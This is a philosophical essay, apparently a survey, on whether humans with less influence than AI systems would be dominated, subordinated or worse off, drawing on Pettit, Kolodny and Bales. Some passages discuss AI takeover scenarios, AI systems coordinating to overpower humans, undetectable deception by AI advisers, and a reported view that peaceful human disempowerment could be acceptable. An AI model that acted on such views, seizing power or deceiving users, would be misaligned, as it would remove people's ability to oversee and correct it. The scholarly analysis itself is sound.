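# Subordination and well-being: would humans be worse off with less influence than AI?

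## The question and its terms

Human disempowerment is the loss of human influence to some other party. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually refers to a future in which AI systems earn most of the world's income and make most of its important decisions. A large literature examines how likely such a future is and how people might prevent it. Whether it would be bad for the people living in it is a separate question. Much of the relevant work is outside AI research, in political philosophy on domination and status, theories of well-being, and social science on people with little power.

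The question has two parts, and answering one does not settle the other. Humans with less influence than AI systems might be subordinate to them, which means ranking below them in a social hierarchy of power, authority or regard. They might also be worse off, meaning that their lives go less well for them. A well-paid servant is subordinate but may live comfortably, and a hermit can be miserable without being anyone's subordinate.

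### A case with numbers

Suppose humans receive all income and make all decisions. Over some decades, AI systems take over most of the work and most positions of authority, and the human share of both income and decisions falls to 1%. In the same period, world output grows a thousandfold and the number of humans stays the same. Average human income is humans' share of world output divided by the number of humans, so it changes by a factor of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Is the average person worse off if they are ten times as rich but humans as a group have a hundredth of their former share of income and decisions?

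The result depends heavily on how much output grows. If output grew a thousandfold, the human share could fall to 0.1% before average human income dropped below its old level. If output grew only fiftyfold, a 1% share would halve average income. The average also doesn't show how income is distributed among humans. If output grew a thousandfold and a tenth of humans owned the entire 1% share, they would have a hundred times the old average income and everyone else would have nothing.

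"Worse off" also needs a comparison. To find out what the loss of influence did to these people, one has to compare their lives with the lives they would have had with more influence, which a before-and-after figure does not show. They are richer than they were but far poorer than they would be with the same output and a human share of 50%, which would have raised average income five hundredfold. However, perhaps humans could have kept a large share only by keeping AI systems out of most work, and perhaps output would then have only tripled. In that case, the loss of share left them richer than they would otherwise have been.

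### Relative and absolute influence

Influence is the capacity to affect what happens, including what other agents do and what institutions decide. Absolute influence is what a party can bring about, regardless of what others can. Relative influence is one party's influence compared with another's, or its share of the total. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how humans might lose control of the economy, culture and the state by small steps. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes in its literature survey that the paper covers losses of both absolute and relative influence.

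Humans' total power and their power relative to AI can move in opposite directions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes AI systems that would try to increase a measure of total human power. One likely side effect is a wider gap in power between individual humans and AI systems. The paper leaves open whether this is undesirable, because the gap would widen only where that raised total human power.

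Absolute and relative influence are easy to separate for income, because a small share of a large economy can exceed the whole of a small one. They are harder to separate for decisions. Some choices multiply as the economy grows, so a richer person can choose among more careers, homes and journeys without taking choices from anyone else. Other decisions concern a single contested matter, such as whether to dam a particular river. A group with 1% of the votes on the dam loses if the other 99% disagree, however rich it is. Thomas Hobbes made the general point in the seventeenth century that when people contend with one another, equal powers cancel out and only the excess of one over the other counts. So in the running case, humans gain absolute influence over whatever money can buy them separately, but lose it over whatever they must settle jointly with the AI group. The AI group is the set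 of AI systems that together hold more influence than humans, whether or not they act as one agent.

These shares belong to humans as a group. In a population of eight billion, the average person's share falls from one eight-billionth of the total to a hundredth of that. Both figures are so small that someone who believes the change harms individuals has to explain how.

### Power over and power to

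Theorists also distinguish power over others from power to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the first idea to Max Weber and to the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Hobbes and later Hanna Pitkin held the second idea, that power is an ability or capacity to act. Some theorists regard power over others as one such capacity, the capacity to impose one's will, while others think the two concepts are too different to combine.

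In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses this distinction to separate three things "disempowerment" could mean when AI systems seize power. Domination is being under another's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the power to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing meaningful things. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Many philosophers hold that unchecked power dominates people even if its holder never uses it. Bales accepts that very capable AI systems would probably dominate humans in that sense, but he concentrates on cases where they actively use the power.

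Bales's central point is that humans would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained it. The quick argument that they would assumes that power has a dual nature, so that when one party gains it another loses it. Bales replies that this argument uses "power" in two different senses. Only domination has the dual nature, because nobody can dominate without someone being dominated. Even power over others need not disempower them, as with a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its good. Power to do things has no dual nature at all. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and more capable, and the patients become more capable too. People usually expect AI systems to gain power because resources and abilities help with almost any goal, but that is a reason to expect them to gain power to do things, which does not directly imply that humans will lose power.

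Bales thinks the gap can sometimes be closed. AI systems might seek power over humans to use their labour or to stop them from interfering, or they might take resources that humans need. Much depends on whether AI systems have goals so vast that no quantity of resources would satisfy them. The argument from labour and interference also assumes that AI systems are strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to find them useful or threatening, and that they would gain more by force than by trade. Bales considers the existing case for such assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled.

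By his definitions, humans in the running case are almost completely disenfranchised but probably not incapacitated, at least as far as money provides the means of a good life. Whether they are dominated depends on whether anything prevents the AI group from taking the remaining 1%, which the numbers don't show. Bales describes a similar case, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He leaves somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because people tend to be more willing to use the word when they think the outcome is bad.

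Other recent uses of "disempowerment" are narrower. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026) it applies to individual users whose beliefs, value judgements or actions an AI assistant distorts, which can happen even if humans hold every position of authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where humans lose both meaningful influence and any realistic means of regaining it, and allows that they might still be numerous and prosperous. Dependence on AI is not enough to meet this definition, since people routinely delegate decisions that they can later take back.

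### Barnett's objection to Dung

The ambiguity came up in an exchange in April 2024, after Leong (2024) shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung in an internet forum post, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and defines disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on human goals they cannot influence.

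Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, objected that the term covers two very different outcomes. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living and are generally treated well. In the other, they live in perpetual poverty and oppression. Barnett thought the first outcome was acceptable and roughly what to expect by default, and the second was much worse and less likely. He said that because the paper doesn't separate them, it allows a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone defends a modest claim and then asserts a bolder one. Here the modest claim is that some outcome in the broad range will occur, and the bolder one is that the outcome will be bad.

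Dung conceded that the notion could have been clearer and said he had mainly meant the second outcome, oppression or extinction. He called both outcomes significant and said there are important ethical differences between them. He said the ambiguity matters only to the fourth premise of his argument, that misaligned AI systems able to disempower humanity would try to do so. Someone who expects AI systems to compromise with humans will think the prosperous outcome much more likely than the oppressive one.

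This reply successfully defends the argument's structure, provided that every premise uses the second meaning. It does not explain what is wrong with the first outcome. Dung's definition of disempowerment includes that outcome, since rich people can be unable to determine their own future. Yet when he turns to ethics, he describes disempowerment as death or very significant harm for about eight billion people. That description clearly fits extinction and oppression. Applying it to the ten-times-richer humans of the running case requires a further argument that a small share is itself a harm or leads to one.

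### Three readings of "entails"

Read strictly, the claim that having less influence than AI systems entails being worse off means that humans could not possibly have less influence without being worse off for it. A single possible counterexample refutes this claim, however improbable. The running case is an obvious candidate if we add that the AI group leaves people secure, healthy and free in their private lives, and that they would not have done better under any alternative. A defender can still reply that influence is so great a good that no amount of these other goods makes up for its loss. Refuting the strict claim achieves little, because something can be worth avoiding even if it does not entail harm. People occasionally survive a fall from a tenth-floor window, for example, but such a fall is still worth avoiding.

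A weaker claim is that losing influence is bad pro tanto, meaning bad in one respect that others may outweigh. The tenfold rise in income does not refute this claim. Bales holds a similar view about domination. He thinks that power can benefit people and still dominate them if its holder does not exercise it for their benefit, and that one must weigh that harm against the benefits. We can test a pro tanto claim by comparing two lives that have the same income, health and company and differ only in influence. If the life with less influence is still worse, influence has a constitutive link to well-being, meaning that it is part of well-being. Experiments cannot settle whether that life is worse, because people could agree on every fact about both lives and still disagree.

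One can also make the causal claim that losing influence usually leads to other losses, such as lower income, neglect by governments or poorer health. Because this claim allows for exceptions, an imagined case of happy powerlessness doesn't refute it. The claim depends on how often groups that lost influence went on to lose other things, by what mechanism, and whether that mechanism would also operate between humans and AI systems. Barnett and Dung disagreed largely about this causal claim. Barnett argued that war is usually more wasteful than trade, even between parties with entirely different aims, so we should expect compromise. Another participant, Wei Dai, replied that economists don't agree on why wars happen. If an AI faction put its chance of winning at 99% and humans put their own at 50%, each side would demand more than the other would grant.

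### Worse for whom, and by what measure

Well-being, or welfare, is what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts it with other kinds of value, since a donation may be morally good without being good for the donor. Theories of well-being fall into three families, a classification that Derek Parfit made standard in 1984, according to *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the fulfilment of a person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people in a way that does not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. Theorists from all three families can accept that influence could be a means to well-being, but they disagree about whether it could be a part of well-being.

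An outcome can be worse for humans without being worse overall, and the difference matters if AI systems have interests of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions AI among the things for which life might go well or badly. In the running case, 99% of an enormous income goes to AI systems. If nothing is good or bad for them, that income adds well-being only where it benefits humans or animals. If they do have well-being, their gains might be many times larger than the human loss, or their suffering might make the outcome bad overall even if humans do very well. In a January 2025 comment on Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Barnett suggested that peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view, and likened humans to a declining aristocracy.

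Bales allows that human disenfranchisement might be just in a society where AI systems had moral status and had more influence because they outnumbered humans. He adds that this would not make disenfranchisement desirable when people are still deciding whether to create such systems.

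## When a difference in influence becomes subordination

Subordination depends on facts such as what AI systems can do to a particular person and how law and custom rank humans and AI systems. These facts can't be inferred from the 1% share in the running case. The philosophers Philip Pettit and Niko Kolodny have worked out in detail which facts of this kind matter. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit defends republicanism, the theory that being free means being dominated by nobody. Kolodny, his opponent, argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people's deeper objection is to standing below someone else in a social hierarchy. Kolodny thinks that only individual human beings can stand above or below one another, but we will assume for now that AI systems can be superiors too.

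### Pettit's account of domination

Republicans take Roman slavery as their model. Slaves depended on their master's will even if the master let them do almost anything. Pettit builds the modern account from single choices. Another agent interferes in someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Replacing an option usually means attaching a penalty to it, so that "criticise the government" becomes "criticise the government and pay a fine". Misrepresentation covers lying about an option and manipulating how the person understands it.

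Domination requires only the power to interfere at will, or nearly at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but leaves the worker alone at election time. Nobody interferes, but the worker still speaks only by the employer's permission. Republican theorists traditionally call such power "arbitrary", by which Pettit means unchecked. The employer's power can be arbitrary even if the employer's reasons are good, because good intentions do not count as a check. Some theorists instead describe dominating power as power that is not limited by the interests of the people under it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

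A check on power prevents domination if the affected person controls it. Someone trying to drink less might give a friend the key to the drinks cabinet, on condition that the friend returns it a day after any request. The friend then limits what the drinker can do, but only under terms the drinker set.

Pettit allows that domination in any single choice may be bad to some extent, but he thinks it is clearly objectionable only when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices people need in order to flourish in their society. His examples include managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house, acquiring material resources and making contracts. The law has to define these liberties so that everyone can exercise all of them at once. Freedom to drive could meet this condition, but not freedom to drive on an empty road. The list also varies with technology and culture,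 so people living among powerful AI systems might need protection in choices that people in ancient Rome did not face.

Pettit thinks citizens have enough protection when they pass the "eyeball test", which means that each can look the others in the eye without good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test depends on whether there is good reason for fear or deference, not on how people feel, so a timid person who cringes before a harmless neighbour passes, while a slave who defies the master still fails. People don't need complete protection from one another to pass. Trivial penalties don't matter, and the prospect of public disapproval may be enough to stop rich people from using some of their powers. The test therefore permits considerable inequality of wealth and influence, as long as the weaker party is secure in the basic liberties.

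### Kolodny's account of subordination

Kolodny uses two characters, Hyman and Loman, to describe how one person can rank above another. Hyman may have power over Loman, as a master has over a slave. Or Hyman may have more power than Loman over other people in a group they both belong to. This second kind is typical of caste, where a high-caste person may be unable to give a particular low-caste person orders but still ranks higher because other people do what high-caste people want. Kolodny treats authority, which is power that rests on settled habits such as obedience, in the same way. Finally, Hyman may receive greater regard than Loman without meriting it. Regard includes respect, courtesy and other people's willingness to serve one's interests.

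People can be regarded unequally even when they have equal power. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, imagines a law under which the announced punishments for assaulting white people are harsher and more condemnatory than those for assaulting black people, although both deter equally well. This law gives white people higher status but no additional power.

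These asymmetries become subordination only when they register with the people involved. As Pettit summarises the book, this can happen through exercise, endorsement or submission, any one of which is enough. Hyman may exercise the power, or may endorse it by welcoming it, by exploiting it (accepting gifts meant to placate, for instance), or by wanting Loman to submit or other people to rank Hyman higher. Loman may submit by worrying about what Hyman might do, feeling grateful for Hyman's restraint, or displaying these emotions, sincerely or not.

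Many hierarchies meet all these conditions and still seem harmless. Kolodny attributes this to tempering factors, which make a hierarchy less objectionable or not objectionable at all. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) illustrates several. An asymmetry may be episodic, as in a one-off encounter between strangers. It may be limited in context, as with flight attendants, who direct passengers only on the plane, or in content, as with teachers, who can command students only in certain matters. It may be escapable, as when an unemployed person can refuse a job offer. Equality elsewhere can also temper a hierarchy, as when one of two friends captains the football team they both play for but they remain equals as friends. Equals may also regulate the hierarchy itself, as when club members appoint a treasurer they can overrule.

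States lack most of these features, because their power reaches almost everywhere and nobody can easily leave. Kolodny therefore adds what he calls secondary tempering factors. Impersonal reasons must justify an office, as the need for safe roads justifies traffic police. Officials must use their power only for those reasons and with no more discretion than the reasons require, so a tax inspector may assess a return but may not excuse a friend. Their decisions must apply to them too, as when legislators pay the taxes they set. They must answer to citizens for how they use power, for instance at public hearings. Citizens must also have equal opportunity to influence how that power is used, such as through equal votes. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, distinguishes these factors from those that preserve equality among citizens, such as equal consideration from the state,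 as when police answer calls from rich and poor districts alike.

Equality at the top of a chain of command can also make up for inequality lower down. If citizens with equal influence control the government and the government controls the police, citizens are less subordinate to police officers, or not subordinate at all. According to Wilson's (2024) review, also titled *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny counts this as control only if the people can decide who holds office, constrain or overrule officials' decisions, and issue directives that officials in fact follow. Voting alone is not enough. Sharp points out that a million slaves who jointly elect their next master remain in servitude, though he thinks Kolodny can reply that equal influence works only alongside the other conditions.

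### How the accounts differ

The most obvious difference between domination and subordination is that subordination covers more cases. Domination always involves a power to interfere in someone's choices, but a person can also be subordinated by having less power over third parties or receiving less regard, even if nobody can interfere with them.

They also differ over awareness. People can be dominated without knowing that someone could interfere in their basic liberties, and may find out only afterwards. The dominating agent does have to know, because it cannot choose to use a means of interfering that it is unaware of. Subordination in Kolodny's sense requires someone to exercise, endorse or submit to the asymmetry. Pettit infers that either party could end it by changing their attitude. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose society gives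 husbands power over their wives. Pettit says that if Torvald has only goodwill towards Nora, and perhaps even regrets his power, Kolodny must regard her problem as solved, whereas republicans would still demand a change in the law.

This inference seems too quick. Exercise, endorsement and submission are each sufficient for subordination, so it ends only when all three stop. Nora is still subordinated if Torvald feels regret but she remains anxious or grateful, or if she is defiant but he still gives orders. Pettit is right, though, that on Kolodny's account subordination could end without any change in the law.

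The accounts also have different thresholds for a serious complaint. Pettit requires that domination reach the basic liberties, while Kolodny requires that the asymmetry be untempered. An AI system with unchecked power over a trivial matter would fall below Pettit's threshold even if nobody could escape it, and a brief, escapable encounter with a powerful system would fall below Kolodny's.

Kolodny and Pettit both treat slavery and caste as their clearest evidence. Kolodny says that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to inferiority. Pettit replies that a slave's main complaint is surely about what the master can do, not about rank. Slavery can't settle this dispute, because slaves are subject to unchecked power and also have low rank. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who calls the wrongness of such cases "heavily overdetermined". Cases that involve one without the other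 are more informative, and some arrangements between humans and AI systems are of this kind.

### Whether domination is everywhere

Kolodny objects that, on the republican view, domination is everywhere. All other people and organisations could together encroach on you if they decided to. So if the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, any group of agents that could unite against you already dominates you. Institutions cannot solve this, because any institution strong enough to restrain all these agents could also dominate you.

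Pettit answers by distinguishing what an agent can do from what might come about. An existing agent dominates you when it has the power to interfere in your basic liberties and knows it. If such an agent might come to exist, or an existing agent might gain that power, you face a risk of domination, which matters in proportion to its probability. Someone already under an agent's power has a further complaint, however unlikely the agent is to interfere. Lovett and Pettit (2018), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, add that probability still matters when designing institutions, which should make non-domination as probable as possible.

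To show when separate people become a dominating group, Pettit imagines someone entering a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer if each knows that the others would back them in ordering the newcomer to leave. If they are equally hostile and don't know they have this support, they pose a danger but don't yet dominate anyone.

In discussing the body that restrains everyone else, Pettit distinguishes groups that can make new plans from groups that can only carry out a limited set of existing ones. A local council can plan a response to whatever danger arises, while the lifeguards it hires may have plans only for particular emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp. Citizens who check a government through elections and courts are like the lifeguards. They are also like drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan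 for attacking cyclists.

Kolodny replies that a group's ignorance of its own power is hardly an external constraint on it, and that the group would probably discover its power. Pettit agrees that it probably would, but says this makes domination likely rather than actual. His answer preserves the definition, but it makes a person's freedom depend on what potential oppressors happen to know about one another. The café customers could learn that by exchanging glances, and AI systems that communicate quickly and readily make new plans might learn it almost as fast. If such systems could overpower humans by acting together, humans would have little security even if the systems had not yet agreed to do so.

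### Domination without a dominator

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) narrows the concept in another way. The example is a mugger with a gun in a park. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, he seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person at whom he points the gun, domination is no different from interference. Pettit's requirement that the mugger be aware of his victims reduces the number of people he dominates, but Gädeke thinks it does not remove the problem.

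Gädeke argues that domination must rest on norms and practices that systematically empower some people and disempower others. A mugger whom the police would arrest has only opportunistic power, so he threatens people in the park without dominating them. In a society that tolerates the mugging of women, the same man dominates the women he has noticed, because others let him get away with it. He doesn't dominate the men, since the authorities would punish him for robbing them. Gädeke calls the people who keep such norms going "peripheral agents". They don't dominate anyone themselves, but the mugger's power depends on them.

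Such norms also affect women over whom no particular man has power. A woman might live and work entirely among women and still face advertisements, films and passing remarks that treat her sexuality as something for men to interpret. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. Icardi thinks this concept has an advantage over Kolodny's account because it explains how people can have a complaint against inferiority when they cannot identify a superior.

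Kolodny replies that Gädeke has described hierarchy rather than domination. In one of Gädeke's examples, a cab driver passes a black person and picks up a white person further back in the line. Kolodny changes the case to a society without cabs, where drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but not to black ones. Refusing someone a lift does not interfere in that person's choices, yet white people in this society have more power than black people. Individual white people are identifiable superiors, and together they may be a dominant group, but they do not dominate black people because they have no power to affect them.

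Kolodny seems right about the word "domination", because it is hard to make sense of domination without a dominator. Gädeke's point about peripheral agents is still useful for AI. A company run by AI systems relies on courts to enforce its contracts and on people to respect its property, and humans could withdraw that support. An AI group that controlled the armed forces might not need that support. Gädeke explicitly leaves aside beings such as a deity or an alien whose power would not depend on human cooperation, because she understands status and domination as practices between humans.

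### Four arrangements

In a society where AI advisers drafted almost every decision and people nearly always accepted the drafts, the advisers would have enormous influence. They would not dominate people, because they could not remove options or attach penalties to them, and people could dismiss them. Nor would people be subordinate, because any hierarchy would be tempered by the fact that people could easily leave the arrangement and the advisers could not command them.

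The right to dismiss an adviser protects people only if they can tell when to use it and can do so without serious loss. Pettit counts deception as a form of interference, so an adviser that could deceive its users at will without detection would dominate them despite their right to dismiss it, because they would not know when to do so. And if people who dismiss their advisers soon lose their jobs to people who keep them, the arrangement is no longer easy to escape.

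In another society, AI-run firms hold most of the wealth, but only humans vote on the laws that govern these firms. Wealth alone doesn't let its owner interfere with others at will. Employment and company law can restrain firms, and Pettit also wants welfare laws, partly so that people whose skills new technology has made redundant don't have to accept contracts that expose them to domination. If such laws work, the firms don't dominate anyone, but a firm that can still cut off a critic's housing or food dominates that critic.

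Offering an unemployed person work at very low pay and in terrible conditions is harder to classify. Icardi notes that Pettit's account does not easily explain what is wrong with this, because an offer the person can refuse adds an option without removing any. She doubts that Kolodny's account does better, since the encounter may be brief and the unemployed person can say no.

The firms have more power over other members of society than any ordinary human, and they use it daily. For Kolodny, this is subordination unless something tempers it. The laws could temper it if humans really control the firms through them. But voting on laws lets people restrain the firms, not necessarily choose who runs them. Money is also a problem. Sharp explains that Kolodny wants substantive limits on inequality of wealth because people can convert wealth into political influence. Firms that own most of the economy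 could pay for campaigns and buy media companies. Humans would then have equal votes among themselves but much less influence over the law than the firms have.

A guardian AI that could overrule any human choice but rarely did so would still dominate everyone if nothing outside it checked its power. Its restraint would make no difference, because people would exercise all their basic liberties only by its permission. It would no longer dominate them if humans had an effective procedure for reversing its decisions or shutting it down.

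The guardian also subordinates people in most versions of the case. Even if it overrules someone only once a year, this is not "episodic" in Kolodny's sense, because the guardian's power is permanent, unlimited and inescapable. Each intervention exercises that power, and people who worry about the next one or feel grateful that interventions are rare are submitting to that power. If the guardian never acted and nobody knew about it, it could dominate people without subordinating them. In a standard example close to this, a gentle giant could interfere with everyone in a community but has no wish to, and exiles himself to a nearby hill. Icardi reports that theorists generally see domination here, whereas on Kolodny's account the giant is nobody's superior.

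Kolodny might be more lenient about a guardian that intervenes only for impersonal reasons and with minimal discretion. Pettit points out that Kolodny leaves open whether a state could avoid subordinating people without giving them equal influence. But such a guardian would still lack accountability, which is another of Kolodny's conditions.

Finally, suppose AI systems have higher legal and social rank than humans. The law punishes damage to an AI system more severely than an assault on a human, and officials attend to AI systems first. But the law also protects every human's basic liberties so well that no AI system can interfere with them at will. Humans are then subordinated but not dominated, provided that AI systems do not merit the extra regard. If AI systems could suffer far more than humans, heavier penalties for harming them might be justified, in which case the penalties would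 not make humans inferior. Higher rank could also lead to domination. If courts always believed an AI system over a human, any system could threaten people with false accusations.

| Arrangement | Domination? | Subordination? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advisers that humans can dismiss | No | No | Undetectable deception, or dismissal at a high price |
| AI-run firms with most wealth, under laws humans vote on | No, if the laws secure basic liberties | Yes, unless humans control the firms through law | Wealth that buys political influence |
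| Guardian AI that can overrule any choice | Yes | Yes, once it acts or people fear or thank it | An external check that humans control |
| AI systems with higher rank | No, if basic liberties are secure | Yes, if the extra regard is unmerited | Rank that brings power to interfere |

People can therefore have less influence than AI systems without being dominated by them. The advisers have far more influence than the people they advise, but no unchecked power over them. Domination also doesn't require the dominated person to have less influence. Pettit holds that a mugger with little power in general can dominate someone when the opportunity arises.

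Having less influence comes closer to being enough for subordination, because Kolodny counts having less power over other people as one form of subordination. But not all influence is power over people. AI systems that mined asteroids could affect a great deal without being able to make anyone do anything. Even power over people subordinates them only if they notice it and nothing tempers it. *Democracy and Social Equality* goes further. It denies that inequalities of power constitute social inequality at all, and treats any connection between the two as contingent.

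The earlier vote on whether to dam a river shows that a group can have little influence without its members being subordinated. Suppose humans cast 1% of the votes because AI systems outnumber them 99 to 1 and every agent has one vote. The AI systems can always outvote them, yet on Kolodny's formal standard each human has as much influence as each AI system. Equal influence on that standard depends only on whether two votes would have the same chance of being decisive if every pattern of other votes were equally likely, an assumption he admits is unrealistic. Pettit sets a stricter standard, under which the losers must have good reason to think that a decision was just "tough luck", meaning that the proper working of the system would have produced it without any hostility or indifference towards them. Humans who lost one vote on a dam might have good reason to think so, but that belief would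 be harder to justify if they lost every vote for a century.

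## Whether humans can be subordinate to AI systems

Kolodny would not accept that an AI system can be anyone's superior. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny lists three features of any relation of inferiority: it is ongoing, one party ranks above the other, and both parties are natural persons, meaning individual human beings rather than states, companies or other artificial agents. If this last condition is right, someone who took orders from AI systems all day would not be their inferior. Pettit, by contrast, allows that any will can dominate, including that of a collective or an artificial agent.

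### The restriction to natural persons

Kolodny's reason is that ranking requires two comparable things. He asks what it would mean to be equal, inferior or superior in status to Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble. The idea seems to him a category mistake. Pettit disagrees with him about much else but accepts this point about collectives.

The restriction rules out fewer complaints than one might expect, because Kolodny finds individuals behind most collectives. If a family jointly owns a slave, the slave is not inferior to the family but is inferior to each member who has power over the slave through belonging to the family. Similarly, citizens cannot be inferior to the state, but they can be inferior to the officials who decide what it does. Sharp quotes Kolodny as saying that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". If AI systems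 replaced every official, there might be no such people, so the restriction, read literally, implies that a country could end its citizens' subordination to officials by giving all the offices to AI.

Whether it is absurd to think that a human could be subordinate to an AI system depends on which words in "individual natural person" matter. Indonesia is not an individual, not natural and not a person in the moral sense. Kolodny's question about status seems to concern only whether something is an individual and a person, not whether it is natural. Nothing that Indonesia could do or receive would make a citizen its equal. It is much easier to imagine being the equal of an AI system that sits on the same committee, has one vote and sometimes loses the argument. If equality with it makes sense, so does inequality. Kolodny explains the restriction by saying that collectives and forces of nature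 belong to an entirely different moral category from individual people. Whether an AI system does too depends on what it is like, and being manufactured doesn't settle that.

In his 2025 replies to critics, Kolodny repeats that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to each other, even if artificial persons have claims of their own. He offers no new argument, saying only that this seems plausible in itself. Pettit quotes a remark that suggests another possible reason, in which Kolodny traces the dislike of subordination to the pecking orders of other social animals. Hens compete for rank with other hens and not with the farmer, so perhaps humans care about rank only among humans. But a concern can extend beyond its original objects, as when people give dogs the parental care that presumably evolved for human children. People can also fear, thank and flatter an AI system that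 answers them, behaviour that Kolodny counts as submission when it is directed at a human.

His workplace cases provide a better test. Even self-employed workers may have to accept unsafe conditions, because competitors who took fewer precautions would otherwise drive them out of business. But some of workers' complaints are hard to understand without a boss. Suppose a boss gives two hours of overtime to one worker and none to another who is just as deserving and wants it just as much. The second worker has a complaint that would not arise if neither had received any. Or suppose a boss has sufficient reason either to fire an employee or to keep him, and says, "Unless you wash my car, you're fired." Kolodny conjectures that claims against inferiority explain what is wrong in both cases.

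If faulty scheduling software assigns the overtime, a worker who gets none has had bad luck or has a complaint against the firm. But an AI manager might have projects of its own, keep the employees who run errands for those projects, and dismiss the rest. The employees' complaint against it looks much the same as their complaint against the human boss. If it is the same, then either an AI system can be a superior or claims against inferiority do not explain the complaint against the human boss. Kolodny could reply that the employees are projecting a human relationship onto a machine. That reply is more convincing for the scheduling software than for a manager that has interests and uses its position to serve them.

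### Rule by automation

If only humans can be superiors, taking decisions away from humans is one way to reduce hierarchy. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) defend this idea for government in *Rule by Automation*. They use "rule by automation" to mean any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law, from cameras that issue traffic tickets to algorithms that decide on bail.

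Sparks and Jayaram start from the rule of law, which republicans value because it replaces an official's will with rules. But officials need discretion to apply laws, so people are again subject to their will. Pettit considers discretion acceptable if citizens can contest decisions, have good grounds to trust officials and share equal influence over the law, and if the law rests on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. Suppose a law that meets all these conditions lets the police search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Because the standard is vague, other authorities will often defer to the officer, so pedestrians will still depend on what the officer decides.

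Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system would remove this dependence. It has no will, so by Pettit's definition it cannot dominate. It has no discretion, so people can predict its decisions and plan their lives around them. It has no moods, so nobody needs to show it deference, and no ends of its own, so it cannot act in bad faith. They also draw on an earlier paper in which Kolodny welcomed the fact that people inherit many of their laws from the dead, because the living have no ongoing social relations with the dead and so cannot be their inferiors. Unlike the dead, machines can enforce and adjudicate laws, but Sparks and Jayaram think that a machine cannot be anyone's social superior either.

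Such a system might carry out the will of whoever installs it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that people would gain something even then, because the officials would have to fix their criteria in advance and could not vary them from case to case. They quote the republican Frank Lovett, who argues that when powerful people have to follow public rules, everyone else at least knows what to expect and has less need to curry favour. Sparks and Jayaram also think a system need not carry out anyone's private will. Elected representatives could commission it, citizens could appeal against its decisions, and designers could restrict it to factors that everyone accepts as relevant. A bank's lending algorithm would fail this standard if customers had no say in who ran the bank and could not contest a refusal.

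In *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, Müller (2023) denies that automation removes the hierarchy. Algorithms can make rule more predictable and less discriminatory, but they only limit how some people exercise power over others, and the people who deploy them remain in power. This objection is strong wherever an agency or company can rewrite the software when it likes. Sparks and Jayaram's conditions answer it in principle, but then the conditions reduce the hierarchy more than automation does. If citizens really control the people who commission the software, those people are already much less the citizens' superiors on Kolodny's account, and automation adds only protection from front-line officials.

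Removing officials' discretion also would not remove laws that rank people, since a machine could administer a caste system with perfect consistency. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Vincent Chiao, who holds that the basic wrong of slavery is that the law makes the slave the master's social inferior, whatever interference it permits.

Sparks and Jayaram themselves expect people to feel uneasy at the thought of a machine sending them to prison, even if the sentence is just. One possible reason is that a machine never has to live under its own decisions, which violates Aristotle's ideal of ruling and being ruled in turn. But few human judges ever stand trial either. The fact that judge and defendant could have been in each other's places doesn't satisfy that ideal, since the same would be true in a society that picked children at random to rule for life.

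Sparks and Jayaram settle tentatively on blame. Officials judge citizens, but citizens can also resent and reproach officials, and officials are vulnerable to this blame. In a caste system, it is out of place for the lower castes to blame the higher ones. People can criticise an automated decision but have nobody to blame for it, just as they have nobody to blame when a clerk follows rules that leave no discretion. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters. They suggest that a marriage in which the partners shared every decision equally but never resented or reproached each other would seem to lack something essential, but concede that society is not like a marriage.

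### Whether the argument applies to AI agents

Almost every step of this argument assumes that the machine has no will. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram concede that people could sensibly blame a highly advanced AI that had something equivalent to a will, but they call the scenario remote from their concerns.

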